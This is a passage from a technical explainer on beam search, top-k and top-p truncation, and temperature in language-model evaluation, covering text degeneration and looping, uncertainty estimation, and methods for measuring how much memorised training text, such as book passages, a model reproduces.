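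Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, using a translation model and a story-writing model. These outputs were nearly always fluent once the length allowed for a complete sentence. So when the mode is bad, there may be good outputs that are only slightly less probable. For LLaMA-7B, where empty text was not the only problem, they used classifiers to steer beam search away from incomplete and irrelevant text. The resulting outputs were more probable than those from ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better.

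An evaluator can exclude short outputs by forbidding the end token for the first few steps. If the program doesn't rescale the other probabilities, each remaining output keeps its original score. The report should state this exclusion, because the search is no longer for the model's most probable output overall.

### Repetition

Repetition is a common failure in longer open-ended text. Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to explain why very probable text tends to be monotonous. If the probability of heads is 0.8, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But a typical series has about 20 tails, and 100 heads comes up only about once in five billion attempts. Text that takes the most predictable option at every point is similarly untypical of what the model writes.

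Recent models still produce degenerate text, often long repeated phrases. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found it in 6.8% of open-ended outputs. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. They counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B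 looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

Part of their explanation is that a model spreads probability over several possible next steps when it can't distinguish the right one. Suppose the training data continue with a useful step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it gives each of the five 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it, and may choose it again the next time. Repeating a phrase also raises the probability the model gives to continuing that phrase.

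Pipis and colleagues tested greedy decoding and sampling but not wider beams. A wider beam would probably not prevent looping. Once a loop starts, its tokens can be almost certain. A thousand tokens at a probability of 0.999 each have a joint probability of about 0.37, compared with about 10⁻⁴⁶ for a thousand tokens of fresh reasoning at 0.9 each. A search for probable text will therefore rank the loop higher, and a wider beam makes the search more likely to find one.

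### Tests of width on newer models

Published tests on recent language models mostly use small widths, and the results vary with the task. Translation still seems to benefit. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that language models translated consistently better with beam search at width 5 than with sampling, though much more slowly. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, from English into 124 languages. Roughly half of the languages benefited from a width of 7, so an average over all of them would hide a large difference between languages.

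Widening the beam can also improve one measure while harming another. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested whether the model Command R answers in the language the user asks for. When the request was in one language and the desired answer in another, the share of answers in the right language fell as the beam widened. For languages outside the Indo-European family, it dropped from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% at width 10. But the share of answers without stray words in the wrong language rose from 94.9% with greedy decoding to 97.1% at width 3. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found a similar problem in a translation system, where wider beams more often produced text in the wrong language, which lowered BLEU.

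Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on problem-solving, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Changing a method's settings usually made the outputs more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Their beam search used widths of only 1 to 3, so the study provides little evidence about wide beams. Beam search also consistently returned less probable outputs than low-temperature sampling. Zenn and Geiping suggest this may be due to length normalisation, which vLLM, the software they used, applies by default. If beam search returns less probable outputs than sampling, an evaluator should check that setting before trying a wider beam.

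The useful beam width depends on how reliable the scorer is. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found no benefit at any width when they ranked reasoning steps by perplexity, a measure based on the model's own probabilities.

### Memorised text, where width hardly matters

Memorised text behaves very differently. Cooper and colleagues tested widths of 20, 30 and 40 on passages from *Winnie the Pooh*, using three sizes of Llama 2. They again set the threshold for an extractable passage at 0.001, this time for 50-token continuations with up to five token edits.

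For the 70-billion-parameter model, going from B = 20 to B = 40 raised the number of extractable passages from 962 to 988, or from 15.64% to 16.06% of the total. The 13-billion-parameter model gained at most three passages and the 7-billion-parameter model at most one. The running time nearly doubled. To keep the comparison fair, Cooper and colleagues had the hardware process about the same number of partial outputs at once for each width. Otherwise the wider beams might have looked faster than they are because they made better use of the processor.

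A memorised passage leaves little room for competing continuations. To reach a probability of 0.001 over 50 tokens, a continuation needs an average probability of about 0.87 per token (the fiftieth root of 0.001). It can include at most three tokens with a probability as low as 0.1, and three only if all the others are certain. It can depart from the model's top choice at no more than nine steps, and use a token from outside the top ten at no more than two. Competing continuations share the little probability left at each step. Unless they are close variants of the passage, they also tend to lose probability quickly, because the model has no memorised text to follow.

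A beam width of 20 is guaranteed to keep a continuation only if its probability is at least 0.05, so the search can lose passages near the 0.001 threshold. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that most of the passages gained at width 40 were close to the threshold.

Exact matches can be checked independently with teacher-forced scoring, which finds 668 extractable passages for the largest model. The beam searches found 658, 664 and 665 at widths 20, 30 and 40. At width 20, the search missed 11 of the 668 and found one that teacher-forced scoring had not. Cooper and colleagues attribute small disagreements of this kind to rounding, which can push a borderline passage over the threshold.

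The search discarded any partial output that could no longer end up within five edits of the passage. This freed places in the beam for useful candidates and probably made the curve flatter. An evaluator who runs a plain beam search, or who doesn't know the target text in advance, may need a wider beam to get equally stable results.

### Beam outputs as weighted candidates

When a question has a short factual answer, most of the probability can also be on a few outputs. Random samples are then often identical, so the evaluator generates the same answer several times. Beam search returns distinct outputs along with their probabilities.

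*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses beam search to estimate how uncertain a model is. A common method is to sample several answers and measure how much they disagree with the one the model gave. With ten samples per question from a small Gemma model, 30% to 50% of the samples were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long. The paper replaces the samples with beam search outputs, each weighted by its share of the beam's total probability.

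Suppose a model answers "1912" with probability 0.6, "1911" with 0.2 and "In 1912" with 0.1, and spreads the last 0.1 over many other outputs. A beam of width 3 returns these three answers, with weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Only "1911" disagrees with "1912", so the estimated disagreement is 0.22. The true value is between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on how many of the remaining outputs disagree and how probable they are. Three random samples could only give an estimate of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and about one time in five all three would be "1912".

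The weighted estimate has no random error, but it leaves out every output outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues state that it is always more accurate than M random samples if the M beam outputs have a total probability above 1 − 1/(2√M), or 0.842 for ten outputs. This threshold seems too low, because their proof uses the largest possible sampling error where it needs the smallest. For example, if ten beam outputs have a total probability of 0.85 and all agree with the answer, while all other outputs disagree, the beam estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.15. The typical error of ten random samples would be smaller, at about 0.11. The claim would hold in every case with a threshold of M/(M + 1), or about 0.91 for ten outputs.

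The method still did well in practice. Tests on six question-answering datasets with six models scored how well the uncertainty estimates picked out poor answers (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). For the simplest estimate, beam search raised every model's average score, by 0.001 to 0.046. In a test on one dataset, most of the gain came with the first three to five beam outputs. The advantage almost disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where samples repeat each other less. A width of 1 is useless here because the search returns only the greedy answer, which is then compared with itself.

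### Finding a wide enough beam

Since the right width depends on the model and the task, an evaluator has to find it by trying several:

1. Fix the other settings, including the truncation, the length exponent, the stopping rule and the maximum length.
2. Run the search on a set of trial items at widths such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40.
3. For each width, plot the probability of the best output found, the result that the evaluation is meant to measure, and the running time.
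4. Stop when another doubling of the width makes almost no difference, using a limit chosen in advance.

With a limit of half a percentage point per doubling, for instance, the *Winnie the Pooh* search would pass at B = 20.

The outputs from every width are worth keeping, because each is a real output with a known probability, regardless of which search found it. The evaluator can pool the lists, remove duplicates, and either take the best output or add up the probabilities of the matching ones. Adding more widths can't make the pooled result worse, even though widening a single search can. In the three-token example, pooling widths 1 and 2 would have preserved the output that width 2 lost.

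Averages can be misleading in comparisons of beam widths. In the *Winnie the Pooh* tests, the mean probability of the extractable passages sometimes fell slightly at larger widths because the wider search had added passages just above the threshold. Following the same passages across all widths avoids this. Plotting separate curves for different languages or types of question also helps, because gains in one group can hide losses in another.

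If the best probability keeps rising as the beam widens but the quality of the outputs falls, the search is working and the model's most probable outputs are poor. The evaluator should then read the outputs and count how many are empty, very short or repetitive. A narrower beam may improve the score, but only because the search misses these poor but probable outputs. That can be reasonable if the goal is good translations, but it makes less sense if the goal is to learn which outputs the model assigns the highest probability.

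The curve can flatten even when the search hasn't found the mode. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, going from width 10 to width 100 reduced the share of search errors by only about four percentage points, and the search still missed the mode for more than half of the sentences. Where possible, the evaluator should compare the results with teacher-forced scores for known texts and check whether the best output's probability is at least 1/B.

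Published results should include the score and running time for every beam width tested. Reporting only the best-scoring width would hide how much the score depends on beam width.

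## Setting the top-k truncation

Top-k truncation limits the search to the k most probable next tokens after each partial output. Cooper and colleagues use a version of beam search, with k = 40, in which truncation also changes the probability of every output that remains. Truncation can therefore change both the output the search returns and the probability the evaluator reports for it.

### The formula and its two effects

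At each step, let y_v be the logit of token v, and let V_k be the set of the k tokens with the highest logits. Under top-k truncation, the probability of v is:

P_k(v) = exp(y_v) / (the sum of exp(y_u) over every token u in V_k) if v is in V_k, and 0 if it isn't

Top-k truncation applies the softmax to only the k tokens with the highest logits. Programs usually do this by setting the other logits to minus infinity before applying the softmax. Dividing each remaining token's original probability by the total probability of the top k tokens gives the same result. For example, if the top 40 tokens have a total probability of 0.98, a token with probability 0.49 rises to 0.50.

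For a whole output of T tokens, the divisions multiply:

P_k(output) = P(output) / (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_T)

This holds if every token in the output is among the top k at its step. If any token is not, truncation gives the whole output probability zero. Renormalisation then makes the remaining outputs more probable.

Both effects grow with output length. If S is 0.98 at every step, the product over 50 steps is 0.36, so each surviving output becomes about 2.7 times as probable, and 64% of plain random samples would have used an excluded token somewhere. Over 1,000 tokens, truncation would remove 63% of samples even if S were 0.999 at every step.

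In practice, S is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token and lower where many tokens are plausible, so renormalisation boosts outputs with uncertain steps more. The program divides all extensions of the same partial output by the same S, which preserves their order. But renormalisation can change the order of extensions of different partial outputs, so a program that pools them before dividing will prune the wrong ones.

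### The three-token example with k = 2

Without truncation, beam search at width 2 returned B1-a-x and missed the mode, A-a-x. With k = 2 and the same width, it runs as follows:

| Step | Leading candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.526, B1 0.474 | A, B1 |
| 2 | A-a 0.405, B1-a 0.242, B1-b 0.232, A-b 0.121 | A-a, B1-a |
| 3 | A-a-x 0.405, B1-a-x 0.129, B1-a-y 0.113 | A-a-x, B1-a-x |

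The first step excludes C and divides the probabilities of A and B1 by 0.95. After A, the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.12, so the search divides both by 0.52, and the first rises to 0.77. After B1, the two leading tokens already total 0.98, so their probabilities hardly change. A-a therefore moves from third place to first and stays in the beam.

With the same model and beam width, the search now returns A-a-x, with a probability of 0.405 instead of 0.200. Every output that begins with C is now impossible; together, these outputs had a probability of 0.05.

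Other values of k give other probabilities:

| k | A-a-x | B1-a-x | All outputs beginning with C | Returned at B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A-a-x |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.129 | 0 | A-a-x |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.090 | 0.05 | A-a-x |
| 6 | 0.217 | 0.090 | 0.05 | A-a-x |
| No truncation | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.05 | B1-a-x |

An output has probability zero until k is large enough to include its lowest-ranked token. Its probability is highest at that k, then falls towards its value without truncation as k grows. The first row is greedy decoding, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes as top-k decoding with k = 1.

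Truncation happened to help the search here, since A-a-x is the mode with or without it. But truncation can also change the mode. Suppose two first tokens each have probability 0.5. The first can be followed by tokens with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and the second by tokens with probabilities 0.40, 0.12 and several smaller values. The best output through the first token has probability 0.35, and the best through the second has 0.20. With k = 2, the best output through the first token stays at 0.35, but renormalization raises the best through the second to 0.385, which makes it the mode.

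The guarantee from the previous section, that a beam of width B keeps any output with a probability of at least 1/B, still holds under truncation, but it applies to the truncated probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version, in which the beam keeps any output with a probability above 1/(B + 1). At width 2 that threshold is one third, so the search was certain to find A-a-x with k = 2. That proves A-a-x is the mode of the truncated distribution, but the model's own distribution may have a different mode.

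### Saving work or changing the measurement

A program can try only the k most probable next tokens for each partial output and still score them with the model's ordinary probabilities, without renormalising. If k is at least B, this saves work without changing the result of a search for outputs of fixed length, because at most B extensions of one partial output can survive anyway. In the example, k = 2 without renormalisation gives the same result as no truncation, which is B1-a-x with a probability of 0.090.

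If beam search keeps only the top k tokens at each step without renormalising their probabilities, a smaller k may make it miss outputs, but it still gives the correct probability for each output it finds. Missing an output is then a search error. With renormalisation, an output containing a token outside the top k has probability zero by definition, so leaving it out is not an error. Two papers that both report "beam search with k = 40" can therefore mean different quantities.

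A third possibility is that the software samples from the top k tokens. According to Cooper and colleagues, Hugging Face's beam search does this when top-k is turned on, which makes the search random. The researchers could easily add their own scoring rule, but they had to write their own search to skip the last pruning and control how end tokens were handled.

An evaluator can tell from one returned output whether a deterministic program renormalises the probabilities after top-k truncation. With length normalisation off, the evaluator can score the output by teacher forcing without truncation and compare the result with the program's score. The two match, apart from rounding, if k only limited the search, and the program's score is higher if it renormalised. Storing S, the total probability of the k kept tokens, at every step lets the evaluator convert one score into the other later.

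### Why memorised text loses little

Truncation at k = 40 removes almost all of a 32,000-token vocabulary, but it should remove few memorised passages. The previous section gave some limits on how far a probable continuation can depart from the model's top-ranked tokens. Cooper and colleagues derive these limits by counting ranks.

A token ranked R has a probability of at most 1/R, since the tokens above it are at least as probable and the total cannot exceed 1. If a continuation uses a token ranked R or lower at c steps, its probability is at most (1/R)^c, even if all its other tokens are certain. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can therefore depart from the top-ranked token at no more than nine steps, because (1/2)¹⁰ is just below 0.001. It can fall outside the top ten at most twice, because (1/11)³ is about 0.00075, and outside the top 40 at most once, because (1/41)²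 is about 0.0006.

An output excluded by k = 40 can have an ordinary probability of at most 1/41, or about 2.4%. Reaching that limit would require 41 equally probable tokens at one step and certainty at every other step. Real excluded outputs should nearly always be far less probable.

The argument applies to one continuation at a time. A measurement that sums the probabilities of many close variants of a passage may include some that are much less likely, and the limits for those are looser. For example, a variant with a probability of 0.0001 can contain two tokens that fall outside the top 40.

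The limits are too loose to be useful for ordinary writing. A worked solution with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ could include about 30 tokens from outside the top 40. If a human-written solution of 500 tokens has a 2% chance of using such a token at each step, it would avoid them all only about once in 24,000 cases, so scoring it with k = 40 would almost always give it a probability of zero. An evaluator who wants to compare a reference solution with the model's own outputs should score both without truncation.

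### When the exact target has probability zero

A memorised text can also contain a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. Llama models were trained on the Books3 collection, whose copy of *The Great Gatsby* contains the misprint "that afternoon whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 tends to correct the misprint when given the preceding 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the best match, with "when" in place of "whe", had a probability of 0.628. The variants within five token edits of the stored text had a combined probability of 0.863, but the reported probability of the exact text was zero.

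The same happens with a hyphen in *Winnie the Pooh*. The stored text has "honey-comb", and the closest output, which has "honeycomb", has a probability of 0.405, while the exact text again has a reported probability of zero. In both cases the model has clearly memorised the passage, but a test for exact matches would miss it.

The published results don't establish that the misprint ranked below 40th and was therefore excluded by truncation. According to the appendix, the comparison takes the probability of the exact text from the beam search results, so a text that the search never returned counts as zero, whether or not truncation excluded it. The totals for this book and model fit that description. Of the 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 qualify only because of near copies. The remaining 2,718 are 20.30% of the 13,390 passages tested, which matches the beam search's rate for exact text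 rather than the 20.91% from teacher forcing.

The zero could therefore mean that k = 40 excluded a token, or that the exact text was possible but was pruned from a beam of width 20. The same uncertainty applies to all 1,289 passages that qualified through near copies and had a reported probability of zero for the exact text.

When beam search doesn't return the exact text, teacher-forced scoring can show whether truncation or the beam removed it. If the text has probability zero with k = 40, truncation excluded it, and if the probability is positive, the beam dropped it. The same pass also gives the rank of every token, so the evaluator can see where the text first leaves the top 40.

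A wider beam may recover a text that the search pruned, but a text that truncation excluded has probability zero, so neither a wider beam nor more random draws can produce it unless the evaluator raises k. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single excluded text also makes the test set's average log probability meaningless. It is better to report the share of zeros separately.

### Top-p truncation

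Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed k arbitrarily excludes good options when many tokens are about equally plausible and lets in poor ones when one token is nearly certain. With 200 equally probable tokens, for example, k = 40 removes 80% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.99, k = 40 still allows 39 others that share at most 0.01.

Top-p truncation adapts the number of tokens it keeps to each case. With p = 0.9, it would keep 180 of the 200 equally probable tokens, but only the leading token in the second case. Since S is always at least p, renormalisation can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1/p, or about 1.11. Over 50 tokens, it can still raise the sequence's probability by a factor of up to 194.

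Top-p can exclude a known target that top-k would keep. If the leading token has probability 0.92 and the target's token has 0.08, p = 0.9 excludes the target, while k = 40 keeps it because its token ranks second. An output excluded by p = 0.9 can have a probability of up to 10% without truncation, compared with 2.4% for k = 40. For text with an occasional misprint or unusual comma, k = 40 may therefore be safer.

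Cooper and colleagues describe, but did not run, a top-p version of their search. It replaces the fixed set of k tokens with the top-p set and divides each token's probability by the set's total. The number of candidates then changes at every step and can become very large when the distribution is flat. A fixed beam width limits this growth, although the final list still varies in length.

In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) tested two combinations of search and top-p truncation. One, p-exact search, applies top-p truncation at every step, renormalises, and looks for the most probable output that remains. The truncation removes the end token wherever it is unlikely, which should prevent the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found with exact search.

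The other, dynamic beam search, applies top-p to the pool of partial outputs instead. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one and keeps the smallest set whose total reaches p, so the beam grows when many candidates have similar probabilities and shrinks when a few hold most of the probability. It uses the rescaled values only to set the beam size and continues the search with the original probabilities. This limits computation without changing the distribution, while p-exact search changes both the amount of computation and the distribution.

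They tested the methods on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. Higher scores are better, and each column shows the best result for any setting:

| Method | English to French (BLEU) | German to English, by character (BLEU) | XSUM summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 40.8 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| p-exact search | 40.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| Dynamic beam search | 40.6 | 33.7 | 36.5 |

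The differences are too small to favour any method. All three got worse when the search became too broad. On English to French, ordinary beam search fell to 11.8 at width 320, and p-exact search fell to 27.8 at p = 0.9. To limit memory use, Shaham and Levy capped the number of partial outputs at 320, or 160 for the character-level task, so p-exact search was not always exact.

These tests measured the quality of translations and summaries from small, older models. They give an evaluator little reason to expect better text from top-p, and they don't show which method finds more of a model's probable outputs.

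### Temperature and hidden defaults

Applying temperature before or after top-k gives the same result. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranks, so top-k keeps the same k tokens, with the same final probabilities. With k = 1, temperature has no effect.

With top-p, the order of temperature and truncation matters. Take the invented distribution from the first section, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and set the temperature to 0.5 and p to 0.8. If temperature is applied first, the two leading tokens total 0.87, so only they survive. If truncation comes first, they total only 0.75, so the third token also survives and ends up with a probability of 0.12. A text that needs the third token is therefore possible only in a program that truncates first.

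Temperature also affects beam search, because the probabilities are renormalised separately at each step. This can change the ranking of partial outputs, as truncation can. Cooper and colleagues keep the temperature at 1, so only truncation changes the model's distribution.

An evaluator may truncate without meaning to. In version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, random sampling used k = 50 unless the user or the model's settings specified otherwise. Many open-weight models come with a file of recommended sampling settings, and some programs load it automatically. Defaults also change between versions, so the safest approach is to set temperature, top-k and top-p explicitly and save the values the program actually used.

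On an open-weight model, the evaluator can also easily test for truncation directly by taking one step with a fairly flat distribution and counting the tokens that have a nonzero probability after all processing. If there are exactly 50, the program is almost certainly truncating at k = 50. If the number changes from step to step, top-p or a similar rule may be active. The raw logits can't be used for this test because truncation is applied after they are computed.

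Hidden truncation is especially harmful when an evaluator compares sampling with beam search. If the sampler truncates and the search doesn't, they use different distributions. An output's sampled frequency may then be several times the probability computed by the search, even though both programs are working correctly.

### Deployed settings or no truncation

An evaluation that estimates how often users will see an output should use the same truncation as the deployed product. If the product samples with k = 40, an output cannot appear if any of its tokens ranks 41st or lower in probability at its step, however probable the rest of the output is. Estimates without truncation would count these outputs and would usually understate how often users see the outputs that can appear.

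Users don't all have the same sampling settings, and providers may change them. Hayes and colleagues ask whether an extraction rate measured at one temperature is still useful to someone who uses another. They point out that calculating the rates for other settings takes little compute, because temperature, top-k and top-p all work on the same logits. For a known text, one teacher-forced pass provides the logits for any number of settings.

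A beam search is less flexible. The evaluator can rescore its outputs under a different k, and the total probability of the matching ones is still a valid lower bound, but a new search with that k might keep different partial outputs and find more.

Not truncating is better for studying the probabilities the model itself assigns. It gives every text a positive probability and avoids an arbitrary cut-off. It also makes models easier to compare, because the same k can remove very different amounts of probability from each.

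Truncation can also increase leakage, because a target that survives it becomes more probable. Hayes and colleagues found a case where a very small k extracted the most. They counted a text as extracted if a single draw had at least a 10% chance of producing it. The extraction rate was about 1.5% with k = 2, 1.3% with greedy decoding, and lower with k = 40 and k = 80. When they allowed more draws, larger values of k did better, presumably because a text doesn't need to be as probable to appear at least once in many draws, but it does need to survive truncation.

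An evaluator concerned about attackers who can choose their own settings should test several values of k. Picking the best k separately for each passage would overstate the danger, because it requires knowing the ranks of the tokens in the text the attacker is trying to obtain.

The threshold for calling a text extractable also depends on k. Cooper and colleagues take their threshold of 0.001 from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which validated it for k = 40 at temperature 1. That threshold would be useless at k = 1, where every prompt has one output with a probability of 1, whether or not the model has memorised anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats the decoding procedure as part of the definition of an extraction test, alongside the model, the choice of prompts, the scoring and the final check. An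 evaluator who changes k should retest the threshold on text the model was not trained on.

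## Measuring memorised text with beam search

Measuring memorised training text is the clearest use of beam search in evaluation. The evaluator already has the target, so checking a result only requires comparing two texts. A memorised passage is also highly probable given its opening, so a search for probable text is well suited to finding it. Beam search returns many slight variations on one text, which is a drawback in most applications. Cooper and colleagues point out that it helps here, because the evaluator wants to find slight variations on a memorised passage.

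### Greedy extraction

The usual test for memorisation uses greedy decoding. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable if the model produces it by greedy decoding when prompted with the tokens that precede it in the training data. They tested the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each training sequence and counted only exact matches, so each passage was scored as either extractable or not.

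Carlini and colleagues tried a beam search of width 100 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. Compared with greedy decoding, it raised the share of extractable sequences by just under 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points at most. The two methods gave the same output 45% of the time. The researchers concluded that the decoding procedure made little difference and used greedy decoding for their other experiments.

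Most later studies did the same. A table in the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) lists greedy decoding for most of the work it covers and beam search for only a few studies. The survey attributes this to greedy decoding maximising the likelihood of generating memorised sequences, but it doesn't always do so. Greedy decoding never produces the Pythia passage from the first section, although a random draw has a 16.2% chance of producing it.

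The small gain from a width of 100 is also weak evidence about what a search can contribute, because the test checked only the search's most probable output. In the *Great Gatsby* passage from the first section, the exact text has a probability of 0.1431 and a slightly altered version has 0.1477, so even a perfect search for the most probable output would fail an exact-match test. The useful information is in the other outputs the search returns, with their probabilities.

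### From yes or no to a probability

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no measure with an extraction probability, the chance that a single random draw reproduces the target exactly. Teacher-forced scoring computes this probability in one pass over the prompt and target, applying the chosen truncation and temperature at each step.

Scoring a known 50-token target after a 50-token prompt requires processing 100 tokens, compared with 99 for greedy decoding. Scoring is usually much faster because the model can process all 100 tokens at once, whereas greedy decoding generates the target one token at a time.

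Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation against sampling. They took 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and generated 1,000 continuations of each. The measured probability of generating the training text at least once matched the calculated probability.

Measuring extraction probabilities uncovers more memorised text than greedy decoding does, and the gap grows with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. The probabilities also separate passages that a yes-or-no test would treat alike, such as one that the model generates in about half of all samples and one that it generates in about one in a thousand.

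### Too many near copies to add up

An exact-match test can still miss memorised text. One passage that Llama 2 70B has memorised from *The Great Gatsby* fails the test because of a space after the dash in "money—that", although the model generates near copies of the passage with a total probability of at least 0.777.

Cooper and colleagues therefore measure the near-verbatim extraction probability, which is the total probability of every output within a set number of edits of the target. They count edits in two ways. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other.

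Hamming and Levenshtein distance can differ greatly. If a model adds one token at the start and then reproduces the passage perfectly, every later token shifts by one place. The Hamming distance could be as high as 50, while the Levenshtein distance is 2, one edit for the added token and one for the last token, which no longer fits. Cooper and colleagues mainly use Levenshtein distance, with a limit of five edits.

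There are far too many near copies of a passage for an evaluator to score each one by teacher forcing and add up the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of the 50 positions in the target allows 31,999 substitutions, which gives about 1.6 million texts within one substitution. There are 1,225 ways to choose two positions, so about 1,225 × 31,999², or 1.25 trillion, texts are within two substitutions. A computer that scored a million texts per second would need about two weeks to score them all for a single passage. There are roughly 7 × 10²⁸ texts within five substitutions, and insertions and deletions add more.

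Nearly all of these texts have negligible probability. For example, replacing "the" with "jazz" in a famous sentence produces a near copy by this definition, but a model is very unlikely to generate it. The evaluator needs a way to find the few near copies with non-negligible probability.

### What sampling costs

The obvious method is to draw many continuations and count how many are near copies. The estimate is right on average, but it takes a lot of draws. The number needed for a 95% chance of at least one near copy follows from the formula in the first section. For a reliable estimate, Cooper and colleagues ask for a standard error of 10% of the true value, which takes (1 − p) / (0.1² × p) draws when the true probability is p:

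| Near-verbatim probability | Draws to detect it with 95% certainty | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

The last row matters most, because 0.001 is the threshold at which Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable. At that probability, 100,000 draws produce about 100 near copies, give or take ten. Making that many draws for each passage is impractical for an evaluator testing thousands of passages from a book.

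A passage from *The Great Gatsby* illustrates the problem. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reproduces it near-verbatim with a probability of about 0.01. After 30 draws, the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to more than 0.10, so the data were consistent both with no memorisation and with a near copy in one draw out of ten. The estimate stabilised only after thousands of draws.

### The constrained search

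Cooper and colleagues' alternative is a beam search with top-k truncation, using B = 20 and k = 40. For one passage, it works like this:

1. Split 100 tokens of training text into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target.
2. Run the model on the prompt, renormalise the probabilities of the 40 leading tokens, and keep the best 20 as the first beam.
3. Extend each of the 20 partial outputs by its own 40 leading tokens, which gives 800 candidates. Discard any that end the text, and keep the best 20 of the rest.
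4. Repeat until the candidates are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all 800 instead of pruning them to 20.
5. Calculate the edit distance between each candidate and the target, and discard those more than five edits away.
6. Add up the probabilities of the candidates that remain.

Skipping the last pruning requires no extra computation from the model, which has already computed the probabilities of all 800 candidates. Cooper and colleagues found that skipping it adds only a few extractable passages overall, but can greatly increase the measured probability of an individual passage.

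For each passage, beam search processes 1,030 tokens: 50 for the prompt, then 20 at each of 49 steps. That is about ten times as many as greedy decoding, or 20 times if the prompt is left out of both counts. Drawing 20 random continuations takes the same number of tokens. If each draw has a 0.01 probability of being a near-verbatim copy, the 20 draws have only an 18% chance of including one. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling would take about 4.9 million tokens, nearly 4,800 times as many as beam search.

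Running time depends on more than the number of tokens. The search needs about 20 times as much memory per passage as greedy decoding to store the model's intermediate results, so fewer passages fit on a processor at once. It also has to rearrange those results every time it prunes the beam.

### Why the sum is a lower bound

The sum is a lower bound, as with the three continuations in the first section, because any missing near copy could only increase it. It counts no probability twice, since the candidates are different texts and a single draw can produce only one. The probabilities are exact for sampling with k = 40.

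The bound holds no matter how many near copies the search misses. If the search prunes all of them, the bound is zero, which is correct but uninformative. This should be rare for memorised text, because the most probable near copies have to use highly ranked tokens at almost every step.

In the Llama 2 7B case above, the search gave a bound of about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 draws, and used a small fraction of the compute. One passage isn't enough to show how large the gap between the bound and the sampled estimate usually is, but an evaluator could run the same comparison on a small random sample of passages and report the typical gap.

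The search can also give an upper bound if it records the probability of each partial output it prunes. The probability of a partial output is the total probability of all its continuations, so the near copies among them can't add up to more than that. Suppose the near copies on the list add up to 0.30, and the discarded partial outputs that could still have led to near copies add up to 0.25. The true value is then between 0.30 and 0.55. In practice the upper bound is often too high to be useful, and Cooper and colleagues report only the lower bound.

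### Pruning by edit distance

The basic search compares its outputs with the target only at the end, so some of the 20 places may go to partial outputs that already differ too much from the target to become near copies. Cooper and colleagues also developed versions that discard these during the search, freeing their places for candidates that could still become near copies.

With Hamming distance this is simple. The program keeps a running count of mismatches for each partial output. Later tokens can't undo a mismatch, so the program discards a partial output once its count exceeds the limit.

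Levenshtein distance is harder, because a later insertion or deletion can realign two texts. Suppose each word is one token, the target begins "the old grey cat sat down", and the partial output is "the grey cat". Two of the three output words are wrong when compared position by position, but the output is only one edit away from "the old grey cat" because it is only missing "old".

To handle such cases, the program compares each partial output with several beginnings of the target. Here the distances are 2 to "the", 2 to "the old", 2 to "the old grey", 1 to "the old grey cat" and 2 to "the old grey cat sat". The smallest is 1, so no continuation can end up closer to the target than that. Once the smallest distance exceeds five, the program can safely discard the partial output. It only needs to check beginnings whose length is within five tokens of the partial output's, because any other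 beginning is more than five edits away.

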